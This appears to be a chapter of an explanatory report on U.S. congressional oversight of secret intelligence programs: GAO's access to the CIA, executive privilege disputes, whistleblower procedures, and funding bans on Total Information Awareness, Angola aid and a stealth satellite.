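GAO audited the CIA's ordinary, vouchered spending from the agency's early years. In the late 1950s it proposed also examining whether CIA programs were efficient and effective. The CIA's director agreed but restricted what the auditors could see. By May 1961 the comptroller general had concluded that the work was pointless under those restrictions. In July 1962 Carl Vinson, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, agreed that GAO should withdraw unless it got better access, and GAO stopped all its audits of the CIA.

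When Hinton testified in 2001, GAO had not audited the CIA for almost 40 years. The CIA usually helped when GAO wanted its opinion on a foreign threat, but refused when a question sounded like oversight. For example, when a House committee asked GAO to evaluate the government's intelligence estimates of the missile threat to the United States, the CIA would not meet the auditors even to explain the general process for producing them. Officials at the Defense, State and Energy Departments told GAO that the CIA had asked them not to cooperate either.

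The CIA argued that Congress had by law made the intelligence committees the agency's only overseers. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel supported this view in 1988, after GAO tried to study how information about Manuel Noriega's drug trafficking had affected American policy toward Panama. The office advised that the statutory duty to inform the intelligence committees (then 50 U.S.C. § 413, now § 3091) created an exclusive system of oversight that did not include GAO.

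Gene Dodaro, who ran GAO from 2008 to 2025, told Congress that neither the section's language nor its history supported this reading. In testimony quoted by McClanahan (2023), a lawyer who wants GAO to have more access, Dodaro said the agencies' resistance had "greatly impeded GAO's work for the intelligence committees" and jeopardized its work for others. GAO has the better argument, because the section specifies whom the executive must inform and does not forbid anyone else to ask. Congress also specifically exempted the CIA's unvouchered accounts from GAO audits, which would have been unnecessary if GAO had no right to audit the agency.

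But the intelligence committees did little to help GAO. Hinton told Congress that the committees had generally not asked GAO to review the CIA, and that GAO had made a "conscious decision" not to press the matter without their support. The committees may have valued being the only people in Congress the CIA had to answer. Senator John Glenn in 1987 and Senators Daniel Akaka and Frank Lautenberg in 2006 proposed bills to confirm GAO's authority, but the bills did not become law.

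### Directive 114

The House tried again in the intelligence bill that became law in October 2010. Its version would have authorized GAO to audit intelligence programs at Congress's request. President Obama's advisers threatened a veto, and the Senate Intelligence Committee was reportedly ready to give way, but Speaker Nancy Pelosi insisted on some role for the auditors. Under the compromise, the Director of National Intelligence had to write rules for GAO's access after consulting the comptroller general. A congressional official called an early draft of the rules "shockingly bad," according to the Federation of American Scientists (2011).

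The final rules took effect on June 30, 2011, as Intelligence Community Directive 114. The directive, ODNI's *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (2011), tells agencies to cooperate "to the fullest extent possible" and forbids blanket refusals of GAO requests. Agencies may no longer withhold information merely because the national intelligence budget pays for a program, and they must justify each refusal in writing.

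The exceptions cover most of what an overseer would want to see. Agencies generally do not have to help with audits of "core national intelligence capabilities and activities," which include collecting intelligence, analyzing it and funding it. They cannot give GAO anything about covert action or about sources and methods. The head of each agency decides how to apply these rules. If an auditor tried to add up the spy satellite agency's forgotten billions, the request would probably concern "intelligence funding," and the agency could refuse it.

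GAO has gained access to information about how intelligence agencies manage themselves. In 2014 it reported that the CIA and seven other civilian intelligence organizations could not reliably say how many contractors they used for their main work or what those contractors cost. A Senate committee held a hearing on the findings that June, and beSpacific's *Hearing Report* describes the hearing as reflecting GAO's "revived intelligence oversight role." The CIA probably would not have taken part in such a review in 2001, when it refused to give GAO even basic information about the number of its classified computer systems.

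### Would more auditors mean more leaks?

GAO's auditors could leak secrets too, but they need the same clearances as the officials they question, and under the 2010 law they face the same penalties for disclosing intelligence information.

GAO (2001) told Congress that GAO had "an excellent record" of protecting sensitive and classified information. That is GAO's judgment of itself, but the CIA's behavior supports it. The CIA let GAO staff read National Intelligence Estimates, which are among its most important assessments, and agreed to give one staff member regular intelligence reports. Yet it refused to show them forms confirming that White House staff had clearances. An agency mainly afraid of leaks would have shared the forms and withheld the intelligence. Hinton said the refusals were unrelated to how highly the material was classified.

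Auditors can also find existing security failures. In 1986 GAO testified that Lockheed had poor control over a special access program's classified documents and that the Pentagon office in charge was not supervising the company effectively (GAO 1986).

### Inspectors general

Most agencies also have an inspector general, an internal official who investigates waste and misconduct and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. Since 1989 the CIA has had one whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. Inspectors general can usually see records that GAO cannot. In May 2004 the CIA's inspector general, John Helgerson, completed a highly critical review of the interrogation program. It found that officers had threatened a prisoner with a gun and a power drill. Most members of the intelligence committees did not learn of the interrogation methods for another two years.

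That access comes with executive control. The CIA's director can stop an investigation by the agency's inspector general to protect vital national security interests, but must then explain the decision to the intelligence committees. The president can also remove an inspector general. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, without the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors general.

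The Pentagon's inspectors published their criticism of the department's delays seven months after losing their chief, so dismissing an inspector general does not silence the whole office. But the next inspector general will know that a damaging report might lead to dismissal. The comptroller general is much better protected, serving a single 15-year term that only Congress can cut short, by impeachment or by a joint resolution. Congress would do best to use inspectors general for records that GAO cannot get, and GAO for conclusions that an agency's head might not welcome.

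### Who will run GAO?

The comptroller general's long term also makes choosing a successor unusually important. Dodaro's term ended in December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown has run GAO since then as acting comptroller general. House appropriators proposed cutting the agency's fiscal 2026 budget by nearly half, to about $415 million, but Congress kept it at about $812 million.

GAO and the administration have been disputing money that Congress approved and the president did not spend. In September 2026 GAO found that canceling $810 million without Congress's approval was illegal. *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO* (Krawzak, 2026) reports that Russell Vought, the White House budget director, called the agency "hyper partisan," and that the administration denies GAO has any authority over the executive branch. A 2025 Supreme Court ruling suggested that GAO might be the only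 party able to sue over such money, according to *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role* (Rosenberg, 2026). GAO has not sued, although members of both parties have urged it to.

On November 16, 2026, Trump nominated Vought's deputy, Eric Ueland, as comptroller general. The law provides for a commission of ten members of Congress from both parties to recommend at least three candidates, but Trump chose Ueland without waiting for it. At his confirmation hearing, Ueland said, "I'm not here as a plant" (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026). He knows Congress well because he ran the Senate Budget Committee's Republican staff. But he would be auditing an administration he had just helped to run, and he would decide whether GAO sends a formal demand to a department that withholds records, or sues it.

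A Senate committee approved the nomination on December 1. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican from North Carolina, has refused to let the Senate confirm Ueland in a single vote with other nominees. He objects to how the White House made the choice, according to Political Wire's *Thom Tillis Confirms He’ll Keep Blocking Nominee* (2026). Raw Story's *Trump snubbed again as outgoing GOP senator stalls 'nuclear' rush* (2026) reports that on December 4 he was still refusing to speed up the vote. Republicans lose control of the Senate in January, so a delay of a few weeks could defeat the nomination.

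## Can the executive refuse to give Congress secret information?

Unlike GAO, congressional committees can subpoena an official's documents and ask their house to hold the official in contempt for refusing. Presidents and agencies sometimes refuse anyway, relying on three legal claims that are easy to confuse because each is a reason for keeping information secret.

### Privilege, state secrets and clearances

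Executive privilege protects confidential advice to the president and the discussions behind official decisions. The theory is that advisers will not speak frankly if Congress can read what they said. Strauss relied on a version of it when he withheld information from the JCAE. In *United States v. Nixon* (Burger 1974), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution supports the privilege but does not make it absolute, so President Nixon had to give his White House tapes to a criminal court. Two months earlier, an appeals court had let Nixon keep tapes from a Senate committee because another committee already had them and the senators had not shown that they needed the tapes to write laws. Executive privilege can therefore block a congressional committee, but the committee can overcome it by showing a strong enough need.

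The state-secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence from a lawsuit. In 1948 an Air Force bomber carrying secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilians on board sued for the accident report. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold the report without showing it even to a judge. The report, which became public decades later, dealt mostly with an engine fire and poor maintenance. The privilege does not directly apply to Congress, because Congress is not trying a lawsuit and can read documents behind closed doors.

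The broadest claim is that the president controls all classified information, including what Congress may see. Its supporters usually cite *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 case about a laborer at a submarine base who lost his job because the Navy denied him a security clearance. Fed Circuit Blog's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* describes the question as whether a federal personnel board could review the substance of that denial. The Supreme Court said it could not, and added that the president's authority over classified information comes from the Constitution and "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant."

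Government lawyers soon used that sentence in other disputes. A Justice Department (1988) brief quoted it in a case about a law limiting the secrecy agreements that officials could make employees sign. A trial judge had ruled that the law intruded on the president's powers. In 1989 the Supreme Court threw out his ruling and advised him to avoid the constitutional question if he could.

*Egan* is weak authority for keeping secrets from Congress, which had no part in the case. The Court also wrote that judges are reluctant to interfere in national security "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise." Attorney General John Ashcroft left out that qualification when he cited the case in a 2002 report on leaks, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2009). The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Permit Access to National Security Information* notes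 that the Court has suggested elsewhere that Congress could set classification procedures.

The executive's best argument is the practical one that the president can hardly command the armed forces or conduct diplomacy if a committee may release any secret it likes. Congress can answer that the Constitution also gives it powers to declare war and to raise and fund armies, and that it cannot use those powers without knowing the facts. Congress has the better legal case, but the executive can still withhold the documents because it holds them.

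### The wiretap letters

In 1976 a House subcommittee under John Moss, a California Democrat, was investigating warrantless wiretaps that the FBI had placed for national security. To get a line tapped, the FBI sent AT&T a letter identifying it, so a private company held the letters. On June 22 the subcommittee's parent committee subpoenaed them, and AT&T was ready to comply.

*United States of America v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company et al* (Leventhal, 1976), an appeals court opinion, describes how the Justice Department and the subcommittee nearly reached a deal. The Justice Department offered edited copies of the memoranda that the attorney general had used to approve the taps. Officials would replace each foreign target's name with a description such as "Middle Eastern diplomat." Congress might have learned more from these memoranda than from the letters, which mostly gave telephone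 numbers. The subcommittee agreed to start with taps from 1972 and 1975.

The talks failed over how to check the descriptions. Moss wanted three aides with clearances, two of them former FBI or CIA employees, to compare a sample of them with the originals and bring back notes. The White House objected because House rules would let any member read the notes. It offered to show the originals to Moss alone, and the subcommittee refused. President Ford then proposed that the attorney general check any description the subcommittee doubted, with an appeal to Ford himself. Moss rejected this too, because it left the executive to verify its own descriptions.

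On July 21, the day before the talks broke down, Buchen sent Ford a memorandum, *Assertion of Executive Privilege by You and Authorization to Bring Action* (1976), on claiming privilege and suing to stop AT&T. On July 22, Ford told the company to refuse, citing "unacceptable risks of disclosure," and the Justice Department sued. The trial judge deferred to Ford's view of the danger and barred AT&T from complying.

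That December, the appeals court declined to decide the case and told the branches to negotiate. By the following May, the Carter administration was offering to show the subcommittee 10 of 217 memoranda on foreign intelligence wiretaps, unedited, but the subcommittee wanted a quarter of the 217.

In the court's second opinion, Leventhal (1977) wrote that the president's claim to complete discretion over national security "does not stand up," because the Constitution divides those powers. He also rejected the House's argument that no court could review its subpoena. Under the court's procedure, the subcommittee's staff would pick 10 memoranda at random and compare the originals with the edited versions. The executive could substitute another memorandum only after showing the judge in private that the edited version was fair and the original was extraordinarily sensitive. If the staff found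 "cheating or deceptiveness," the court would reconsider what Congress needed.

The ruling gave Congress the independent check on the executive's editing that Ford had refused. But the order against AT&T stayed in force, so the subcommittee did not get the letters it had subpoenaed. The branches settled, and the court dismissed the case in 1978. Leventhal observed that if the Justice Department had held the only copies of the letters, it could have refused to hand them over, citing the earlier decision on Nixon's tapes. Congress was in a stronger position because AT&T also had copies and was willing to provide them.

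### Bargaining over documents

Most disputes end in a bargain of this kind without a judge. Officials black out passages, put the documents in a guarded reading room, or show them to a few members. Each arrangement gives Congress some information but makes it harder to use. Blacked-out names can prevent staff from checking a claim, and a member who reads a document alone is as isolated as Rockefeller was.

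How much secret information Congress gets depends heavily on what the president needs from it at the time. Members of the Senate Intelligence Committee spent more than a year asking for the Justice Department's legal opinions on killing American citizens who had joined al-Qaeda abroad. President Obama let them read some of the opinions in February 2013, the day before their hearing on John Brennan's nomination to run the CIA. Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, complained at the hearing that officials had barred its staff from reading them. The White House provided more opinions in March, just before the committee voted on Brennan.

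### Why contempt and lawsuits take years

A committee with no such leverage can ask its house to hold an official in contempt. Each house can arrest people who defy it, but neither has done so since 1935. Instead, Congress refers the matter to a federal prosecutor, who works for the president. The Justice Department has said since 1984 that it will not prosecute an official for obeying a president's claim of executive privilege.

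Congress can also sue, but the House has little time to finish a case. A House subpoena expires at the end of the two-year Congress in which it was issued, though the next House can issue a new one. The Senate doesn't face this deadline because it continues from one Congress to the next, but the law that lets it enforce subpoenas in court excludes federal officials who refuse on the government's behalf.

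The dispute over Fast and Furious, a failed investigation of gun smuggling, shows how long such disputes can take. A House committee subpoenaed Attorney General Eric Holder in October 2011. The House held him in contempt in June 2012, prosecutors declined to charge him, and the House sued in August. A judge ordered the Justice Department to hand over documents in January 2016, and the parties settled the remaining issues in 2019, four years after Holder left office.

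### Newer rulings on subpoenas

In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), the Supreme Court considered House subpoenas to President Trump's accountants and banks for his financial records. It told judges to ask whether Congress needed the president's papers, whether the subpoena was broader than necessary, how well Congress had explained its legislative purpose, and how much the request would burden the president. The records were private and not privileged, so the ruling does not directly cover secret programs, but it gives a president more ways to contest a subpoena for personal papers. A House committee began receiving the accountants' records in 2022, more than three years after its first subpoena.

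Also in 2020, the federal appeals court in Washington held that the House had standing to enforce a subpoena against Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, whereas GAO had failed to establish standing in its suit against Cheney. McGahn testified in June 2021, 26 months after the subpoena and after a new president had taken office.

The committee investigating the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol moved much faster, because President Joe Biden declined to claim privilege over most of the White House records it wanted. Former President Trump sued to block their release and lost in the appeals court in December 2021. In January 2022, the Supreme Court also refused to block the release. These cases suggest that a change of president can help a committee more than a good legal argument can.

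Subpoenas to companies remain a promising way for Congress to get secret information. Co-Equal's *Congressional Subpoenas for Telecommunications Records* contrasts the 1976 AT&T case, in which the Justice Department sued the company that held the records, with a 2022 suit that a court dismissed because people generally cannot sue Congress over its subpoenas. A suit against the company can end differently.

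### What members may reveal

The Constitution bars anyone outside Congress from questioning members about their speeches or debates there. On June 29, 1971, Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska used this protection to publicize the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. He called a late-night meeting of his subcommittee on public buildings, read parts of the study aloud and put the rest in the record. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that a grand jury could not question Gravel or his aide about the meeting, but that the grand jury could investigate his arrangement with a private publisher because publishing a book was not legislative work.

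A member can therefore reveal a secret on the floor without going to prison. But the member's house can censure or expel them, and officials may stop sharing secrets with the committee. After Harrington told the press about Chile, the House Armed Services Committee voted to bar him from its classified files.

The 1976 resolution that created the Senate's intelligence committee also set up a formal procedure for releasing secrets. The committee votes to disclose the information and notifies the president, who has five days to object personally and in writing. If the president objects, the committee can take the matter to the full Senate. Senators then meet in closed session and decide whether to publish the information, keep it secret or leave the decision to the committee.

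The Senate appears never to have used this procedure to overrule a president. It came close in November 1975, before the rule existed, when President Ford asked the Church committee not to publish its report on CIA plots to assassinate foreign leaders. The Senate debated the request in secret and adjourned without a vote, and the committee published the report. Two months later the House voted to keep the Pike committee's report secret unless Ford approved its release, and somebody leaked it to the press.

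Members of Congress who follow secrecy rules can do little more than hint. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the intelligence committee, warned that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how officials interpreted the Patriot Act. Few people understood what he meant until Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the NSA was collecting records of Americans' telephone calls.

### A legal route for whistleblowers

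Congress also needs to hear from employees who know things that officials have not told it. In 1998 the Senate considered a bill that would have protected employees who took classified evidence of wrongdoing directly to Congress. The Justice Department (1998) called the bill unconstitutional because the president would lose control over how and when members received such secrets. Senator Shelby, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, rejected the administration's claim to "ultimate and unimpeded authority" over the information. But Congress passed a law closer to a House bill that the department accepted, one that routed complaints through the executive branch.

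The U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* sets out the main version of the procedure. An employee or contractor of an intelligence agency reports an "urgent concern" to the inspector general. An urgent concern can be a serious abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity, a lie to Congress, or a deliberate attempt to withhold an important fact from Congress. Someone who finds that officials have hidden a program from the committees could therefore report it this way.

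The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible and then sends it to the Director of National Intelligence, who has seven days to forward it to the committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee may still go to the committees, but must first get the director's instructions on how to do so securely. The law sets no deadline for those instructions, and nobody can challenge the director's or inspector general's actions in court.

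Employees also need protection from retaliation. The 1998 law offered none, according to *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024), a Congressional Research Service report. Employees gained specific protections in 2012 and 2014, and contractors gained most of theirs in 2018. Snowden said he had gone to the press partly because the official route did not protect contractors. An employee punished for a complaint can appeal to a panel of inspectors general, but the agency does not have to follow the panel's advice.

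### The Ukraine complaint of 2019

On August 12, 2019, an intelligence employee complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to investigate Joe Biden, who was then campaigning to run against Trump. Inspector General Michael Atkinson found the complaint credible and urgent, and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence. Maguire consulted the White House, which told him that executive privilege might cover much of the complaint.

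The Office of Legal Counsel's *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) advised that Maguire did not have to forward the complaint to Congress. At the time, the law covered only intelligence activities under the director's authority, and the lawyers reasoned that a president's diplomatic phone call was not one. That reading of the definition was defensible, but Atkinson pointed out that earlier directors had forwarded complaints even when they were not urgent concerns.

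Atkinson told the intelligence committees that a complaint existed, without describing its contents. Public pressure then led the White House to release a record of the call, and Maguire forwarded the complaint on September 25, about three weeks late. The House impeached Trump that December, and the Senate acquitted him. Trump fired Atkinson in April 2020.

Congress later closed the gap that the Justice Department's lawyers had found. Since 2022, the inspector general has had sole authority within the executive branch to decide what counts as an urgent concern, and a concern no longer has to involve an activity under the director's authority. Congress did not set a deadline for the director to give security instructions.

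### The Gabbard complaint

In May 2025 an intelligence employee filed a complaint about the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard. It alleged that she had restricted the distribution of an intelligence report for political reasons, and that her office's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime. The acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, found the allegation about the report not credible and could not reach a conclusion about the one against the lawyers. The employee then asked to take the complaint directly to the congressional intelligence committees.

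Eight months later, the employee's lawyer told the Associated Press that the complaint still had not reached Congress (Klepper 2026, *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions*). Gabbard's office denied any delay and called the complaint baseless. On February 2, 2026, the day the Wall Street Journal revealed the complaint's existence, her office gave the inspector general instructions for sending it to Congress, according to The Daily Beast. The Gang of Eight could then read a heavily redacted copy.

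Johnson's successor, Christopher Fox, attributed the delay to the complexity of the material, a government shutdown and the change of inspectors general, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’*. He also said Gabbard had not known that she had to give instructions. Fox had been an aide in Gabbard's office before he became inspector general, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Gabbard’s office denies wrongdoing amid scrutiny over whistleblower complaint* (2026). These explanations may be true, but they do not remove the conflict of interest. When a complaint concerns the head of another intelligence agency, the law lets that person pass it to a superior to forward, but it has no such arrangement for the Director of National Intelligence.

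The eight leaders then asked for the intelligence report itself. Gabbard's office told congressional staff on February 13 that it could not provide an unredacted copy because of executive privilege. According to the New Republic, which cites the Wall Street Journal, the report covers an intercepted conversation between two foreigners about Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law. In a letter released by Senator Warner's office (2026), Warner and Himes called the privilege claim unprecedented and asked whether Trump had made it himself. They added that the employee still had no instructions for contacting the committees.

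If the description of the report is right, the privilege claim is weak, because a conversation between two foreigners is not advice to the president. The administration's real objection was probably to sharing sensitive intelligence. That is a claim about control of classified information, and Congress has passed laws requiring officials to share such information with it.

Gabbard has since left office. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, and Himes, who will chair the House committee, plans to investigate the treatment of intelligence officers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*. As chairman, he will be better able to subpoena the report than when he signed the letter. If the administration still claims privilege, the House may have to file a lawsuit it cannot finish before its subpoena expires.

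## Has a legislature ever stopped a secret program by cutting its money?

A committee that cannot get documents can try to end a program by refusing to fund it. Congress cut off money for a covert war in Angola in 1975 and 1976, after newspapers had exposed it. In 2003 Congress banned spending on a Pentagon data-mining program that was already public, but parts of the program then continued in secret. The Senate Intelligence Committee also spent years trying to cancel a spy satellite while other committees kept funding it.

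### Total Information Awareness

Soon after the September 11 attacks, retired admiral John Poindexter and his friend Brian Sharkey took Pentagon officials a plan to detect terrorist plots by computer, according to National Journal (2006). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range military research, hired Poindexter in 2002 to run the program, called Total Information Awareness.

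Poindexter had been President Reagan's national security adviser during the Iran-Contra affair. A jury convicted him in 1990 of deceiving Congress about it, but an appeals court later overturned the convictions. Members of Congress who worried about what the government might do with their constituents' records now had to rely on his assurances.

The Department of Defense's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) describes how experts would imagine attacks on the United States and list the preparations each would require, such as buying plane tickets to scout a target, paying for specialized training or purchasing bomb materials. Analysts would then search databases for those combinations of transactions, instead of looking for anything unusual. The department said its tests used only invented data and intelligence that agencies had collected legally.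 But a working system might need records such as airline reservations, nearly all of which concern innocent people.

The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* shows why false alarms were a serious problem. Suppose DARPA had narrowed its search to a million transactions, of which 5,000 involved terrorists. If the system caught 30 percent of those and wrongly flagged 30 percent of the rest, it would find 1,500 transactions involving terrorists and raise 298,500 false alarms. Investigators would have to check 200 cases for each one that involved a terrorist. DARPA answered that it would flag people only after several different checks, but it had no test results yet to show that this would work.

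The program became controversial in late 2002. That November, a Pentagon official put its cost at $10 million for the year, while a privacy group put it at $112 million. The Congressional Research Service could use DARPA's public budget documents to explain the difference. The $10 million paid only for combining the tools into one system, while Poindexter's office had requested $137.5 million for all 16 of its projects. If the program had been secret, outsiders would have had only the official's figure.

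### From a report to a ban

In January 2003 Senator Ron Wyden proposed an amendment to a large spending bill, and the Senate accepted it unanimously. His office listed supporters ranging from the conservative Eagle Forum to the American Civil Liberties Union. The amendment became law in February. It gave the administration 90 days to send Congress a detailed report on the program, or the program would lose its research money. The president could avoid the cutoff by certifying that the report was impracticable and that stopping the research would endanger national security.

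Wyden had also anticipated that officials might move the work elsewhere, so his text, in the Congressional Record's *Making Further Continuing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2003* (2003), covered successor programs and any component transferred to another agency. Officials needed a law specifically authorizing them to deploy or transfer any component, except for military operations abroad and some foreign intelligence work.

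The Pentagon delivered its report on May 20, the last day allowed. It had renamed the program Terrorism Information Awareness, saying the old name had led some people to think the government meant to compile dossiers on Americans. The report disclosed that nine military and intelligence organizations, including the NSA and the CIA, had joined a network for testing the tools. Agencies that might want to keep the technology were therefore already using it when Congress began to consider a ban.

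The two houses disagreed that July. The House bill, in the Congressional Record's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), restricted only the system's deployment. The Senate voted to end the research too, anywhere in the government. Rosenzweig, Scardaville and Nguyen (2003), in *Senate Should Restore TIA Funding*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, objected that Congress would be abandoning a potentially valuable tool before anyone knew whether it worked. This was a reasonable argument for the House's approach, since research on invented data threatened nobody's privacy, but that approach required Congress to trust officials not to go beyond research.

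Poindexter's office then lost much of what trust it had. One of its projects would have let people bet on future events, including terrorist attacks, in the hope that the odds would help predict them. Wyden said discovering this project gave him another reason to keep pressing, according to Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003). Poindexter resigned in August. On September 25 Congress finished a defense spending bill that cut off the program's funding.

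### The exception in section 8131

The ban is section 8131 of the act, and the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003) prints the full text. Its broad opening prohibits spending money from "this or any other Act" on the program under either of its names, on "any successor program" elsewhere in the government, or on the individual components DARPA had developed.

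The same sentence exempts "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence," as described in the act's classified annex. The quoted phrase could cover much of what Poindexter's office had been building. A reader of the public law cannot tell which tools Congress meant, how much they cost or which agency received them.

The act describes this excepted program as "hereby authorized." That phrase probably met the general rule that agencies may spend money on intelligence only when Congress has specifically authorized it. It may also have given the specific permission that Wyden's February law required before officials could transfer a component.

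Congress did restrict deployment of the excepted tools to military operations abroad and to foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens. These limits did not apply to research, and they were slightly weaker than those in the February law, which had protected "United States persons," a legal term that includes permanent residents as well as citizens.

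The negotiators ordered DARPA to close Poindexter's office immediately, but let the agency keep four projects, including translation software and a system for detecting disease outbreaks. The Defense Department's inspector general reported in December that section 8131 had ended funding for most of the program's components.

News reports differed on how long the ban would last. Government Executive called it permanent, while IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead--Long Live TIA* reported that the program had lost its funding through 2004. The IEEE Spectrum account is probably closer to the law, because a restriction in a yearly spending act normally expires with that year's money unless Congress clearly extends it. The phrase "any other Act" does not clearly refer to future years.

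### Basketball and Topsail

In February 2006 the reporter Shane Harris revealed in National Journal that two of the most important components had moved to the Advanced Research and Development Activity, a research group at NSA headquarters that built technology mainly for the agency.

One was the prototype that tied the other tools together. Hicks & Associates, a consulting firm where Sharkey was an executive, had won a $19 million contract in 2002 to build it. After Congress acted, Sharkey told subcontractors by e-mail that "a new sponsor has come forward" and that they would now call the work "Basketball." Another employee reminded staff that the old program "has been terminated and should be referenced in that fashion." A public Pentagon document showed that Basketball had funding until at least September 2004, and described it in the same words as the original contract.

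The other component was Genoa II, software to help analysts and policymakers anticipate attacks. It became "Topsail," and Hicks's parent company received a $3.7 million contract for it in October 2005. According to SourceWatch, Newsweek reported two weeks before Harris's article, citing two officials, that the core of Total Information Awareness survived under that name. By the time the article appeared, the Air Force laboratory managing Topsail's contracts had said the project was being canceled for lack of money.

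Wyden asked about the transfers at a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing that month. The Director of National Intelligence and the head of the FBI said they didn't know whether Poindexter's projects had moved. Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA until the previous year, said, "I'd like to answer in closed session."

DARPA's office closed and most of the components lost their funding, so National Journal's conclusion that Congress had stopped the program "in name only" is too strong. But Congress did not end the central work, because the surviving prototype was the part meant to combine the separate tools into a single system.

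Congress was much more successful at ending public knowledge of the program than at ending the program itself. In May 2003 anyone could read a long official report on its methods, budget and schedule. Less than three years later, the senator who had led the campaign against it could not get a public answer on whether it still existed. According to National Journal, the prototype's technology for protecting privacy may also have been dropped or scaled back after the move. If so, the ban damaged the part of the program that its critics had most reason to want.

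Whether anyone broke the law depends on the annex. If it covered Basketball and Topsail, Congress had allowed the agencies' work, and the lawmakers who wrote the exception had themselves moved it out of public view. If the annex didn't cover them, the two projects look like the successors that section 8131 prohibited.

### Angola

Congress had written a more effective ban a generation earlier. In 1975 the CIA was secretly arming two factions in Angola's civil war against a third, the MPLA, which had Soviet and Cuban help. *Clark Amendment article*, a history of the dispute on Brooklyn College's website, describes circumstances unusually favorable to the operation's opponents.

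Dick Clark, an Iowa Democrat who had just become chairman of the Senate's subcommittee on Africa, toured the region and met the leaders of the factions. In September the New York Times exposed the scale of foreign involvement. In November the operation ran out of money, and the administration had to ask Congress for more. A CIA official told the Foreign Relations Committee that spending had reached $32 million. Edward Mulcahy of the State Department, who arrived late and did not know what the CIA had disclosed, claimed that American involvement had not increased since 1974. The committee unanimously backed Clark's proposal to ban covert aid.

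Senator John Tunney of California moved faster. He asked the chairman of the Appropriations Committee how much money the defense bill contained for Angola, but the chairman refused to tell him. Tunney then proposed a ban on spending for Angola as an amendment to the bill, which President Ford could not easily veto. Senator Jacob Javits noticed that officials could still find money outside the Defense Department, so he broadened the ban. The Senate approved the amendment by 54 votes to 22 on December 19. The amendment covered only that year's defense money, but the Clark Amendment, which Congress passed in early 1976, had no end date.

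The Clark Amendment barred aid for military or paramilitary operations in Angola, whichever agency provided it and whatever officials called it. It may not have ended all secret activity there. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2016), an official collection of diplomatic records includes evidence of covert action in Angola under President Carter.

The best evidence that the ban held is that the Reagan administration spent four years trying to get it repealed. Officials would be unlikely to have done so if they had found an easy way around it. The administration wanted to arm UNITA, one of the factions the CIA had supported, and began pressing for repeal in 1981. The House refused until July 10, 1985, when it voted 236 to 185 for repeal, according to Voteview's *99th Congress > House > Vote 199*. The administration then told the Senate Intelligence Committee about a plan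 for $15 million in covert aid (The Intercept, 2021).

Ending American aid did not stop the war or prevent an MPLA victory. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger blamed Congress for the outcome, but the CIA assessment *Angola* judged that the Clark Amendment had no decisive military effect. The assessment did cite the debate in Congress as one reason South Africa began withdrawing its troops in January 1976.

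Both senators lost their seats, Tunney in 1976 and Clark in 1978. Clark's opponent used Angola to portray him as weak on defense. Other issues also hurt both men, but a Senate aide later recalled that Clark's defeat made Democrats reluctant to try similar bans.

In September 1986, after the ban had ended, the House also voted 229 to 186 to let the new covert aid continue without the open debate that opponents wanted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The House*.

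### A satellite the Senate committee couldn't cancel

The third case was a satellite program, reportedly code-named Misty. Its satellites were designed to be hard to detect in orbit, so that other countries would not know when to hide things from them. The space shuttle launched the first one in March 1990, and four amateur observers in Europe and Canada soon found it, according to the National Security Archive's *The Spy Satellite So Stealthy that the Senate Couldn't Kill It* (2004). A second reportedly followed in 1999. By 2004 the projected cost of the next generation had risen from $5 billion to almost $9.5 billion.

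The Senate Intelligence Committee voted unanimously in 2003 and 2004 to cancel a program it could not name publicly. Both times, negotiators on the defense spending bill kept it funded. On December 8, 2004, Ron Wyden and Jay Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, objected to the program on the Senate floor without identifying it. According to that day's Congressional Record, Wyden said other systems could do the job for far less, and that changes in adversaries' practices had made the technology less useful. He invited colleagues to the committee's offices for a briefing. He and Rockefeller also joined two other Democrats in refusing to sign the final intelligence bill.

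Reporters soon identified the program as Misty. According to *Fight Over Secret Satellite Program Is Revived* (Starks, 2007), Rockefeller's office said security officials had approved his remarks in advance, but Republican leaders considered disciplining the senators.

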